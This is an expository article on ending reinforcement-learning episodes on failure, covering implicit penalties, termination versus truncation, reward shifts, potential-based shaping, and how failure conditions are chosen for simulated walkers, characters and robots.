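# Ending Training Episodes on Failure: Early Termination as Reward Shaping and as a Safety Constraint

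## What it means to end an episode on failure

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The agent acts on an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot, or a road. Training usually proceeds in episodes, which are separate attempts that each start fresh. Many designers end an episode as soon as something goes wrong, such as a robot falling over, a car hitting a wall, or a joint passing its limit. This is called early termination, and the test that triggers it is called the failure condition.

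Ending an episode on failure saves computing time, since a fallen robot seldom produces useful data. It also changes the problem the agent is solving, because an agent that fails loses whatever reward it would have collected in the rest of the episode. The designer may never have calculated how large that loss is.

### A walker that falls

For example, the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a small simulation in the widely used Gymnasium software library, models a torso on two legs in a flat world where the only directions are forward, back, up and down. The state describes the walker at one moment with 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the joints, and how fast each part is moving. An action is a set of six torques, one for each hip, knee and ankle. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In most current work it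 is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

After each action, the simulator advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Walker2D's reward is a survival bonus of 1 for each step on which the walker has not fallen, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty for effort of at most 0.006 per step at the default settings. A walker moving forward at one metre per second therefore receives a reward of about 2 per step.

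The torso starts at a height of about 1.25 metres. If it drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres, or tilts more than one radian (about 57 degrees) in either direction, the walker counts as unhealthy and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode runs to a time limit of 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. If a setting is used to turn off the failure condition, a fallen walker stays on the ground until the time limit.

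States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical model in this field. The agent's aim in an MDP is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from the present moment onward:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away, which is less than a second for the walker, counts for about 37% of its original amount. The value function V(s) is the average return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. In Walker2D, an upright, steady posture has a high value, and a steep forward lean has a low one if falling reduces the return. Whether it does depends on what rewards are added to the return after a fall.

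### The target and its termination flag

No algorithm can wait for an endless sum to finish before it learns anything. Most therefore rely on bootstrapping. After a single step, the algorithm takes the reward that has just arrived, adds its current estimate of the value of the next state, and uses the total as a target. It then moves its estimate for the earlier state a little towards that target. For a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the target y as

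y = r + γV(s′) if the episode goes on,

y = r if the environment itself ends the episode at s′.

Programmers usually fold the two cases into one line with a termination flag f, which is 1 if s′ meets the failure condition and 0 if it does not:

y = r + γ(1 − f)V(s′)

The flag replaces the estimated future reward with zero, on the grounds that nothing more can happen after a terminal state. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) describes a terminal state as one in which every action leads back to the same state with a reward of 0. A state that the agent can never leave is usually called an absorbing state. Mathematically, then, the fallen walker stays in an absorbing state forever and receives no further reward or penalty.

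An example with invented numbers shows what the flag does. Suppose the walker trips while moving at one metre per second. The step on which its torso drops below 0.8 metres earns a reward of about 1, all of it for forward speed, because the current version of Walker2D gives the survival bonus only on healthy steps. Suppose also that a fallen walker can still move forward a little, and that the estimated value of being on the ground is 20. The target for the state before the fall is then 1 + 0.99 × 20, or 20.8, if the failure condition is off, and 1 if it is on.

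Ending the episode imposes an implicit penalty of 20, even though the reward function contains no such term. The 20 is the continuation value, the return that the agent would expect if the episode went on, and termination replaces it with zero. If lying on the ground had a negative value, for example because the reward function heavily penalized ground contact, replacing that value with zero would be a gain.

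The low target then spreads backwards, because the state just before the fall now has a lower value, which lowers the target for the state before that one. After many updates, the value function is low across all the postures from which the walker tends to fall. The policy changes in turn. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded human movements, describes how this works in the policy-gradient methods it uses. Each update compares the return that followed an action with V(s), and makes the action more likely if the return was higher and less likely if it was lower.

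### Failure endings and time limits

A time limit also ends episodes, but not because the agent has failed. A walker that is still upright at step 1,000 would have kept walking if the simulation had continued, so the target should keep the term γV(s′) and the flag should stay at 0. Gymnasium calls an ending termination when the state triggers it and truncation when a time limit does. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. An agent loses nothing by crossing the line on course for a crash if the finish is a termination, but it should drive as though the race continued if the finish is a truncation. Confusing the two harms learning. Pardo and colleagues trained a one-legged hopper in episodes of 200 steps, and with bootstrapping at the time limit it learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.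 Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, saw significant gains from the same correction with a different algorithm, especially for simulated bodies that often reached the time limit.

For years the common software interface made this mistake easy. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned a single signal named "done" for both kinds of ending and kept the reason in a side field that many programmers never read. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the four tutorials that ranked highest in a July 2022 Google search for a popular algorithm handled the two cases correctly. Gymnasium now returns a separate signal for each. Newer toolkits also keep them apart. The sample configuration in *Terminations*, from the manual for the robot-training library mjlab, registers "fallen" as a failure and "time_out" as a truncation.

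Some endings are hard to classify. Towers and colleagues count any ending that depends on the state as a termination. The Farama Foundation's post on the interface says that a robot stepping over a boundary is a truncation if the boundary is only a physical restriction and has nothing to do with the task. The two definitions disagree about this case because the robot's position triggers the ending. The post's approach seems more useful to a designer. Setting the termination flag to 1 makes the agent learn as if no reward, positive or negative, came after that point, and a designer can't tell from the robot's position alone whether the agent should learn that.

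### Failure as a cost

A designer who wants fewer falls can also leave the episode running and ration the falls. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which adds a second signal to the MDP: a cost c at every step, separate from the reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) allows for several costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost and a budget d, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

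maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected return and J_C(π) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] is the expected discounted sum of costs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks this among the most popular ways to state a safety requirement, partly because the cost side has the same form as an ordinary value function, so that the existing machinery carries over.

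The budget limits the average cost per episode. Suppose the walker incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends on the ground, the budget is 10, and there is no discounting. A policy that falls in one episode out of fifty and stays down for 500 time steps is within the budget, and so is a policy that spends ten time steps on the ground in every episode. Whether either is acceptable depends on how much a fall damages the machine.

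A Lagrangian method solves a CMDP by training the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes. The weight λ sets the penalty for each unit of cost, and the method adjusts it during training. In the update rule in *SafeDiSTL* (2026), λ rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is under it.

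### What the ending does to training

Under a cost constraint, the fallen walker keeps moving, collecting reward and producing data. Early termination stops all three at once.

Ending an episode on failure removes future reward. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained one-tenth-scale racing cars on a real track, and they call this loss of reward a hidden collision penalty. Their cars could back away from a wall and drive on within seconds, but the usual training target counted no reward after any collision.

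Early termination keeps failed states out of the training data. An untrained walker might fall 50 steps into a 1,000-step episode, and without early termination the remaining 950 steps would show it on the ground. Peng and colleagues argue that data from early training would then consist mostly of characters trying and failing to get up, and that modelling those states would take up much of the neural network's capacity. They compare this to class imbalance in ordinary machine learning, where one kind of example far outnumbers the rest.

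Ending an episode on failure limits which states the agent visits. Once a Gymnasium environment reaches a terminal state, the agent cannot take another step until the environment resets. If a walker's episodes end when it falls, it never encounters the states that follow a fall, so it gets no practice at standing up again. Reducing the share of fallen states in the data would still leave it some experience to learn from.

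In most code, ending an episode at a fall both removes future reward and keeps fallen states out of the data, but a designer can separate these effects. If the simulator runs on after a fall and gives zero reward for every remaining step, whatever the walker does, the return is the same as under early termination, but fallen states fill the data. If the simulator instead resets at the fall but the target keeps its γV(s′), no future reward is removed and no recorded step starts from a fallen state. Nothing then corrects the estimate V(s′), so the algorithm goes on using what is in effect a guess. Time limits rarely cause this problem, since a walker that is upright at step 1,000 looks much like one that is upright at step 400. Pardo and colleagues consider bootstrapping valid at any ending that the environment does not itself impose, but add that it needs reliable predictions.

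An experiment that only switches early termination on and off changes all of this at once, so it cannot show which effect caused the result. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) comes closer to isolating the loss of future reward. It studies policies that train under an expert with an emergency stop. The stop always ended the episode, but the learning target could either treat it as terminal or not. The paper reports that treating it as terminal made interventions rarer, even with the reward for an intervention fixed at zero. However, the policy's success rate at its actual task collapsed, because avoiding the stop outweighed everything else.

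Ending an episode on failure is an old device. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describes such a task and notes that the agent maximises its return by avoiding failure for as long as possible. In research on walking and running, fall detection was standard by 2017. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess and colleagues (2017) ended their planar walker's episodes when it fell. They gave their humanoid a constant reward per step, which, combined with termination on falling, encouraged it to stay on its feet. In *DeepMimic*, Peng and colleagues (2018) reported that such rules were prevalent. Some systems tested whether the torso touched the ground, and others whether parts of the body had dropped below a set height. But papers tended to mention these rules only in passing, and Peng and colleagues wrote that "their impact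 on performance has not been well evaluated". They began to evaluate it by training characters with and without early termination.

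## Calculating the hidden penalty or reward in an ending

A designer can calculate part of that impact before training. The calculation uses the rewards the agent would collect if the episode continued, the discount factor γ, and the termination reward r_e. Some designers add this one-time reward, usually negative, when a failure condition ends the episode. If the designer adds none, r_e is zero.

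### When ending pays better than going on

Suppose the agent is in state s and can either end the episode, for a return of r_e, or go on. Going on is worth the continuation value C(s), which is the average return under the agent's current policy. Training pushes the policy towards the option with the higher return, so the agent comes to prefer the ending exactly when

r_e > C(s).

If r_e is zero, the sign of C(s) determines whether ending the episode is a penalty or a reward. With a reward of +1 on every step, γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the continuation value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a fall that ends the episode loses the agent 100. If the reward is −1 on every step instead, the continuation value is −100, and the same failure condition lets the agent avoid that loss by falling.

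If the code adds r_e to the reward for the last step, the exact comparison is between r_e and γC(s′), where s′ is the state from which the episode would have continued. At γ = 0.99, γC(s′) is one per cent smaller in magnitude than C(s′).

C(s) depends on the agent's current ability as well as the reward function. If the reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, continuing has a high value for a trained walker but a negative value for a beginner that thrashes in place. The beginner gets a higher return by falling, which ends the episode, and may never discover how much reward walking would bring.

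What C(s) measures depends on the state in which the designer applies the rule. For an upright walker, C(s) is the reward it would earn by staying up, so it measures the total loss from falling. For a walker already on the ground, C(s) is the reward it would still have earned there, so it measures only the loss from ending the episode. The implicit penalty of 20 in the earlier example was of this second kind. If only upright walkers receive the +1 and a fallen walker can never get up, the walker loses 100 by falling, with or without early termination. If the walker receives the +1 in any posture, the whole loss of 100 comes from ending the episode.

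### The ending as an absorbing state

A termination reward also fits the picture of an ending as an absorbing state, provided that the state pays (1 − γ)r_e on every step instead of 0. Its total value is then

(1 − γ)r_e × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = (1 − γ)r_e / (1 − γ) = r_e.

At γ = 0.99, a termination reward of −100 is therefore equivalent to receiving −1 per step forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses this device in its theory of failure penalties, in which a system that fails enters a sink state immediately and stays there.

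This makes the preference rule easier to apply by eye, because it turns a one-time reward into a per-step reward. With r_e = 0, ending the episode is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever, so an agent that expects to average −0.2 per step does better by ending it. The equivalence holds only when γ is below 1. At γ = 1, the formula would give the absorbing state a reward of zero whatever the value of r_e, so the designer has to count r_e as a single reward followed by zeros.

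### Adding a constant to every reward

When episodes can terminate early, adding a constant to every reward can reverse the agent's choice, even though the constant favours no state over any other.

Suppose a walker is 50 steps from its goal, with γ = 1. Each step gives a reward of −0.1 for effort, and arriving gives 3. Going on is worth 50 × (−0.1) + 3 = −2, while falling with r_e = 0 is worth 0, so the walker does better to fall. Adding 0.1 to each step's reward raises the value of going on to 3, so the walker does better to finish. Any constant above 0.04 would be enough, and so would a termination reward below −2.

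The constant has this effect only because the fall shortens the episode. Suppose instead that a fallen walker lies on the ground for the remaining 50 steps at a reward of 0. Before the shift, lying there is worth 0 and walking is worth −2. The shift adds 5 to both, raising them to 5 and 3, so lying down is still better by 2. When every episode has the same length, a constant shift adds the same amount to every return and does not change their ranking.

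De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, explain that subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it best to end the episode as fast as possible, while adding a large enough constant makes it best to prolong it. They study reward centring, which subtracts the average reward from every reward to make learning easier. For a walker that averages a reward of 2 per step, centring would bring the rewards to around zero and nearly eliminate the implicit penalty for falling, which is about 200 at γ = 0.99 without centring. A designer who switches on centring may not realise that it changes this penalty.

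The constant can also be arbitrary when a system learns its reward function from people's preferences between stretches of behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that adding a constant to the learned function it analyses leaves the fit to those preferences unchanged, so the data do not determine the constant. In tasks of varying length, that constant can decide whether ending is desirable. The paper proposes explicitly adding the absorbing state, which transitions to itself forever with a reward of 0, to give the learned rewards a fixed zero point. It also suggests that this problem may partly explain why researchers in the area often force all episodes to the same length.

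When ending an episode carries a hidden reward for failure, the search for a good policy can lead to a false solution. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, balanced a simulated pendulum using a controller with one adjustable number, θ. The torque is θ times the angle of lean, so a negative θ pushes the pendulum back upright and a positive θ pushes it further over. The penalty at each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque. The best θ is about −0.1. When they ended episodes at a lean of more than 2 radians, a false solution appeared at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum past the limit and the penalties stop.

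The false solution disappeared when Hämäläinen and colleagues added a bonus for every step before termination, or when they converted the costs into rewards between 0 and 1. If no reward is negative, C(s) cannot be negative, so an ending with no reward or penalty is never better than continuing. They therefore suggest non-negative rewards as a default, which spares the designer from tuning a bonus or a penalty. However, the conversion slowed the optimisation in their pendulum tests.

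### The survival bonus as a deliberate shift

A survival bonus is a deliberate constant shift in the per-step reward. A bonus of 1 per step raises C(s) by up to 1/(1 − γ) without changing r_e. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots from human motion data, includes such a bonus to discourage premature termination and keep the total reward positive.

A bonus can be too small or too large. Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, ten times each, and scored the policies without the bonus. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 did far better than the other two. Too small a bonus led to a walker that falls forward, and too large a bonus led to one that balances without taking a step.

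The preference rule accounts for the falling walker. A lunge forward earns some speed reward before the episode ends, and without a bonus a beginner has little to lose by ending it. The standing walker needs one more calculation, here with invented numbers. Let the bonus be b per step, and let walking earn an extra 1 per step at a risk p of falling on each step. Standing still is perfectly safe and worth b/(1 − γ). Walking is worth (b + 1)/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Setting the two equal gives

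p = (1 − γ)/(γb).

With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of b = 1, walking has a higher return than standing still as long as the walker falls less than about once in 100 steps. At b = 5, it has to fall less than about once in 500 steps. A learner that has only just learned to stand is unlikely to be that reliable, so it stands still and gets no practice at walking, even though good walking would have a higher return.

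### How the hidden penalty varies

A designer who writes r_e = −100 knows what a failure costs. The implicit penalty has no such fixed size. It depends on the discount factor, and it can depend on the time left. For a reward of +1 per step, an ending forfeits these amounts:

| Discount factor | 10 steps left | 100 steps left | 1,000 steps left | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
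| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |

Each entry is (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), where n is the number of steps left. The entries apply if the training target treats the time limit as a real end, which gives the agent less and less reason to avoid falling as the limit approaches. If the target keeps the term γV(s′) at the time limit, the last column applies at every step, and the agent loses as much return by falling on step 990 as on step 10.

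Moving γ from 0.99 to 0.999 can multiply the hidden penalty or reward by ten, even if the designer only meant to make the agent more far-sighted. Massiani and colleagues note that when safe states carry negative rewards, a longer horizon can encourage failure, because the agent counts more of the future negative rewards it would avoid by failing.

The later an episode ends after a mistake, the smaller the penalty for that mistake. A walker may be unable to recover well before its torso drops below the limit, and it keeps collecting reward as it falls. At +1 per step and γ = 0.99, a bad step that ends the episode 50 steps later loses the walker about 61 in discounted reward, compared with 100 if the episode ended immediately.

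The penalty also varies from state to state, because it equals the reward the agent would have earned by continuing. In the walker's 50-step journey, continuing is worth 3 − 0.1k with k steps to go, so the walker gains by falling when it is more than 30 steps from the goal and loses when it is closer. Suppose instead that a robot's only reward is 10 for reaching its goal, with γ = 0.99. A collision forfeits about 9 if it happens 10 steps before the goal, but only about 1.3 if it happens 200 steps before. An untrained robot that never reaches the goal forfeits nothing. The implicit penalty is therefore smallest for robots that have learned least and for those that have already collected most of the available reward. It doesn't depend on how much damage a collision does, so a designer concerned about damage needs an explicit penalty, sized by the bounds that Massiani and colleagues derive or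 by experiment.

### Why an ending can change the best policy

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to speed up learning. One form of it provably leaves the best policy unchanged, and it would be convenient if early termination belonged to it. Potential-based shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. The proof is in a 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which also shows that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other change carries this guarantee without further assumptions about the task.

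The guarantee rests on cancellation. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the terms for an episode that runs for N steps, from s₀ to s_N, and finds that the shaping changes the return by

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions don't affect the starting potential, but they do affect the final one, because they determine where and when the episode ends. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that this leftover term disappears if the task never ends and does no harm if there is a single fixed absorbing state, but that episodic tasks in general meet neither condition.

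Grześ gives an example with two terminal states, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100, so the agent should choose the second. If the first has a potential of 1,000, the second a potential of 10, and the state before them a potential of 0, shaping changes the rewards to 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the wrong state for any γ above 10/99, roughly 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. Cancelling only the final shaping reward is not enough, because differences in potential between the states just before the end could still mislead the agent.

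Early termination cannot be rewritten as potential-based shaping. Suppose a designer tries to use shaping, with γ below 1, to give a loss of 20 at a fall and no extra reward for steps between upright postures. A walker keeps returning to the same postures, and going round a loop of k steps without extra reward requires γᵏΦ(s) = Φ(s), so Φ(s) must be zero. The potential of the terminal state must also be zero, so the formula gives the fall an extra reward of zero instead of a loss of 20. Early termination also changes where actions lead, which shaping never does. A fall leads to an absorbing state instead of to the floor, from which the walker might have got up.

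An ending can therefore change the best policy, but it does not always do so. If the best walker never falls, a penalty for falling does not reduce its return. The best policy may change when the best behaviour passes through a state that the failure condition forbids, such as a dive over the finishing line, or when the hidden penalty is negative and so acts as a reward.

The same algebra shows how to make a survival bonus neutral. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant potential of c/(γ − 1) adds c to every ordinary reward. Since the terminal potential has to be zero, the last step receives c/(1 − γ) instead. For a bonus of 1 at γ = 0.99, the designer would have to give the walker a reward of 100 for falling, which equals the discounted bonuses it would have collected from that step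 on by never falling. A survival bonus discourages falling only because designers omit this correction.

De Asis and colleagues use the correction, with the sign reversed, so that reward centring preserves the best policy in tasks that can end. In a grid world with a reward of −1 per step, their centred learner completed episodes much faster than the ordinary one, and on simulated robots it never did worse after tuning. But a correction that preserves the best policy can still make it harder to learn. To an untrained agent whose value estimates all start at zero, falling would appear to be worth 100 and staying up 1. Müller and Kudenko warn that such large terminal terms can draw early exploration towards any ending, or drive it away from all of them, including the goal.

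### What the end-of-episode signal gives away

If an ending carries a reward or penalty of its own, an agent can learn from endings alone. This was a problem for Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), who wanted to see what agents learn without any reward from the task. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, they trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The only reward was for curiosity, measured as a neural network's error in predicting the agent's next observation, so an agent received more reward by going where the network predicted badly.

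The usual end-of-episode signal would have spoiled the experiment. Burda and colleagues measured prediction error as a squared quantity, which is never negative, so a death that ended the episode could only reduce the agent's future reward. The agent would have learned to stay alive whether or not anything in the game was interesting. In many games, staying alive is most of what there is to learn. Their example is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks and loses a life by missing it. A reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score, even though it isn't based on hitting bricks. With negative rewards, they add, the agent would try to end the game as quickly as possible. The game's designers decided what counts as dying, and a training target that uses the end-of-episode signal passes some of that knowledge on to the agent.

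Under the heading "Death is not the end", Burda and colleagues describe removing the signal that marks death as the end of an episode. The target kept its γV(s′) term when the agent died, with the start of the next game as s′, so death became a transition like any other. They say earlier experiments without task rewards had neglected this point. With the better of two screen encodings, their agents still collected more game reward than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games.

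The agents still avoided death, but for a different reason. Dying sent them back to the opening of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In the preference rule, the value of dying was now the value of starting again instead of a fixed zero, so an agent had reason to avoid death only while continuing offered more surprises than starting again.

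## Choosing failure conditions for simulated characters and robots

An Atari game's designers have already decided what counts as dying, but whoever sets up training for a simulated character or robot has to decide what counts as failure. They also decide how far the character or robot may stray before the episode ends, whether the rule changes as it improves, and where the next episode begins.

### Which event counts as failure

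A fall is the obvious failure condition for anything that walks. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to copy recorded walks, kicks and flips, and ended the episode when a part such as the torso or head touched the ground. The character then received zero reward for the steps that remained. The reward on each step ranged from 0 to 1 according to how well the character matched the recording, so falling could only reduce its total reward.

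To find out what this rule contributed, they trained four skills both with it and without it, in which case every episode ran for the full 20 seconds. They also tested reference state initialization, which starts each episode at a random moment of the recording instead of at the beginning. For the final scores, they switched early termination off and started the character from a fixed pose. Scores range from 0 for the lowest possible return to 1 for the highest.

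| Skill | Early termination and random starts | Random starts only | Early termination only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 | 0.730 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 | 0.717 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 | 0.858 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.981 |

With random starts in both cases, early termination more than doubled the score on the three acrobatic skills but made almost no difference to walking. The policies trained without it could keep collecting reward after a fall in the test, as they had in training, so the test did not put them at a disadvantage. Most of the figures come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues say the behaviours were consistent across several. Chance could easily explain the 0.006 gap on walking, but is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 0.4 on three skills.

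Without early termination, the character could fall over and then mime the motion while lying on the ground. Peng and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes only make worse, even though a much better policy exists. In the reward formula, matching the recording's joint angles has a weight of 0.65 and matching its joint speeds has a weight of 0.1. Only the remaining 0.25 depends on the positions of the hands, feet and centre of mass. A character on its back can still match the recording's joint movements, so it could collect up to three quarters of the reward without getting up, and an unskilled attempt at a real backflip ends on the ground anyway. With early termination, the character gets no reward for miming on the ground.

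Class imbalance is a different problem. Fallen characters fill the early training data, which would slow learning even if lying on the ground earned no reward. This experiment can't separate the effects of the two problems.

With early termination but no random starts, the character never turned over in the air when attempting the backflip, even though it scored 0.730, which looks close to success. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright. With the failure condition, it had learned not to fall, and the hop was an easy way to do that. The character learned to flip only when some episodes started in the middle of a flip.

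A rule about falling also has to fit the skill. Peng and colleagues trained headspins, rolls and getting up from the floor as well, and a rule against any head contact with the ground would end a headspin as soon as it began. Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, with a robot that rides on two wheels, jumps onto metre-high tables and does front flips. In one manoeuvre, the robot starts upside down and uses its head's contact with the ground to right itself. Their rule therefore ends an episode when the robot falls or hits the ground unexpectedly.

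On uneven ground, falls are easier to detect by contact than by height. The tasks in *DeepMimic* include climbing irregular stairs and jumping down from a two-metre ledge, where a minimum torso height would be of little use unless the designer measured it from the ground directly below.

How much a failure condition helps depends on the body and the task. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, a paper that argues for automating the design of training environments, removed one design choice at a time from three standard robot tasks. They trained a policy on each version and scored all the policies in the same plain environment, without any of the aids. Removing early termination had these effects:

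| Task | Failure condition | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllegroHand, a robot hand holding an object | The object falls from the hand | 38,777 | 0 |
| Humanoid | The torso drops below a set height | 7,554 | 705 |
| Anymal, a four-legged robot | Any part except a foot touches the ground | −45 | −43 |

Park and colleagues' figures show that early termination significantly improved training for the hand and the humanoid, but they don't support the paper's claim that it did so in all three tasks. The four-legged robot did better without it by 2, a negligible difference in a task where removing the hand-designed reward lowered performance by 2,744.

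The pattern makes sense if early termination helps most when failure is both likely and hard to undo. A hand that has dropped its object can do nothing useful for the rest of the episode, and an untrained policy drops it often, whereas a four-legged robot seldom falls. Reda and colleagues similarly observed that two bodies in the standard locomotion benchmarks, the four-legged Ant and the two-dimensional runner HalfCheetah, are so stable that they settle into much the same posture from many different starting poses. HalfCheetah has no failure condition, only a time limit.

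A designer can't tune the failure condition separately from the rest of the environment. Park and colleagues tried improving one part of the environment at a time, such as the reward, observations, actions or termination condition, and kept each change that helped. In all three tasks, this search could get stuck at a poor combination, and they had to change at least two parts together to reach a better one.

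Reda and colleagues found that too large a survival bonus produces a walker that stands still, and that the choice of actions also matters. In most of these benchmarks, the policy sets the torque at each joint. When the researchers had it choose target angles instead, and left a simple controller to work out the torques, learning got stuck more easily because one constant set of angles is enough to hold the body upright and collect the bonus on every step. The two-legged walker was affected most, and it helped to train it first from a wide range of starting poses, many of which it could not survive by holding still, and only then from the usual one. Their tests used fairly simple bodies and one learning algorithm, so the best settings may differ for a more complex robot.

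Failure conditions can include events other than falls. Fahmi and colleagues also end an episode if a joint reaches its position or speed limit, if the rear wheel spins too fast, or if a motor exceeds its rated torque, speed or power. For most manoeuvres, they also end it if the robot lands too hard on its wheels. A simulated robot could carry on at full reward after any of these events, which would damage a real one. They note that the rules deter violations because the average reward per step is positive.

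### How tight the limit should be

When the robot has a recorded motion to follow, the designer can choose a maximum deviation from it and define failure as exceeding that limit. The episode then ends well before a fall.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2021) took this idea to an extreme in *Learning and Exploring Motor Skills with Spacetime Bounds*. A spacetime bound is the set of states the character may occupy at a given moment. In their main experiments, the centre of mass had to stay within 0.2 metres of the recording along each axis, the body and joint angles within about 40 degrees, and the hands and feet within half a metre. The character received a reward of 1 for every step inside the bounds. When it left them, it received 0 and the episode ended.

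The reward contained nothing else, so the failure condition defined the whole task. With a discount factor of 0.95, a character that could otherwise stay inside the bounds indefinitely lost 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in discounted return by leaving them. This loss was the same at every point of the motion, whereas a reward for closeness would have made some moments worth more than others.

Treating every moment equally matters most when a recording has one difficult passage. If the reward measures closeness to the recording, a character can skip a fast spin and lose only a little reward. Ma and colleagues tested this on a break dance with two full turns in the air. Characters trained with the bounds performed the turns. A character trained with only a closeness reward left out the hard parts, and one trained with the original *DeepMimic* method failed completely.

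The bounds also make training less sensitive to bad recordings, because they don't reward the character for copying errors. Characters trained with bounds jogged recognisably after learning from jogging motions that an animator had sketched in a few poses, but those trained without bounds did not.

Ma and colleagues compared how many simulation steps each method needed before the character could perform a skill for 20 seconds without falling. Their method needed fewer steps on six of eight skills, including walking (4.1 million instead of 23.8 million) and a cartwheel (17.4 million instead of 30.5 million). It needed more on the other two, a jump (41.6 million instead of 25.7 million) and a backflip (41.2 million instead of 31.2 million).

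These figures don't measure the value of the bounds alone. The method also used the recorded joint angles as default actions, so the neural network only had to learn corrections. Ma and colleagues say this makes learning much faster. The method also had a better way of choosing starting poses. The break dance is better evidence for the bounds, because that comparison included a version of their own system with a closeness reward instead of the bounds.

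In tests with bounds of different sizes, looser bounds gave a more relaxed walk. For a cartwheel, very tight bounds made training fail, and very loose ones hardly changed the result.

A small example from the same paper illustrates the difference. A point moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared. It starts at rest at zero and must be back there, at rest, five seconds later. Many paths satisfy this. If the point must also pass through a window on the right after a third of the time and a window on the left after two thirds, most of those paths are ruled out. The remaining paths occupy a much narrower band than the windows, because the point can't accelerate fast enough to reach the rest of the space.

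Gravity and joint strength allow so few ways to do a cartwheel that loose bounds on position and tilt are enough to determine the motion. There are far more ways to walk, so the bounds determine what the walk looks like. Ma and colleagues advise tighter bounds when the recording is good and the designer wants to reproduce it closely, and looser ones when the recording is poor or the designer wants variety. With loose bounds, they produced new styles of the same dance by adding rewards for low or high energy. When they used the same style rewards with a reward for staying close to the recording instead of bounds, the character mostly ignored the style or failed at the skill.

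The designer also has to decide which errors should end an episode. Ma and colleagues found it easy to set limits on the joints but harder to set them on the centre of mass, because no motor controls the centre of mass directly and small horizontal errors add up over time.

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, avoid this difficulty by leaving horizontal position out. They train policies for real humanoid robots, which follow human recordings several minutes long that include sprints, cartwheels and spinning jumps. An episode ends in either of two cases:

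- the height or tilt of a chosen central part, usually the pelvis or torso, differs too much from the recording;
- the height of any hand or foot differs too much from the recording.

A robot that has drifted a metre to the left or turned slightly has not failed. Liao and colleagues consider some drift inevitable on a physical robot, and their tracking target keeps the recorded height but uses the robot's own horizontal position and heading. Ending episodes for this drift would penalise the robot for errors that the rest of the system allows.

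Measuring height against the recording also solves the headspin problem. A fixed minimum height would end every episode in which the human performer crouches or gets down on the floor. A limit on the height difference between the robot and the performer lets the robot go down when the performer does, and ends the episode if it goes down at any other time.

### Changing the rule during training

A failure limit that suits a trained robot may be wrong for one that has just started training. In *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum*, Babadi, Naderi and Hämäläinen (2019) start with a strict limit and relax it. They end the episode if the reward for a step drops below a threshold. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends mostly on how well the character copies a reference walk. The threshold starts at 0.75 and falls steadily to 0.5 by the end of training.

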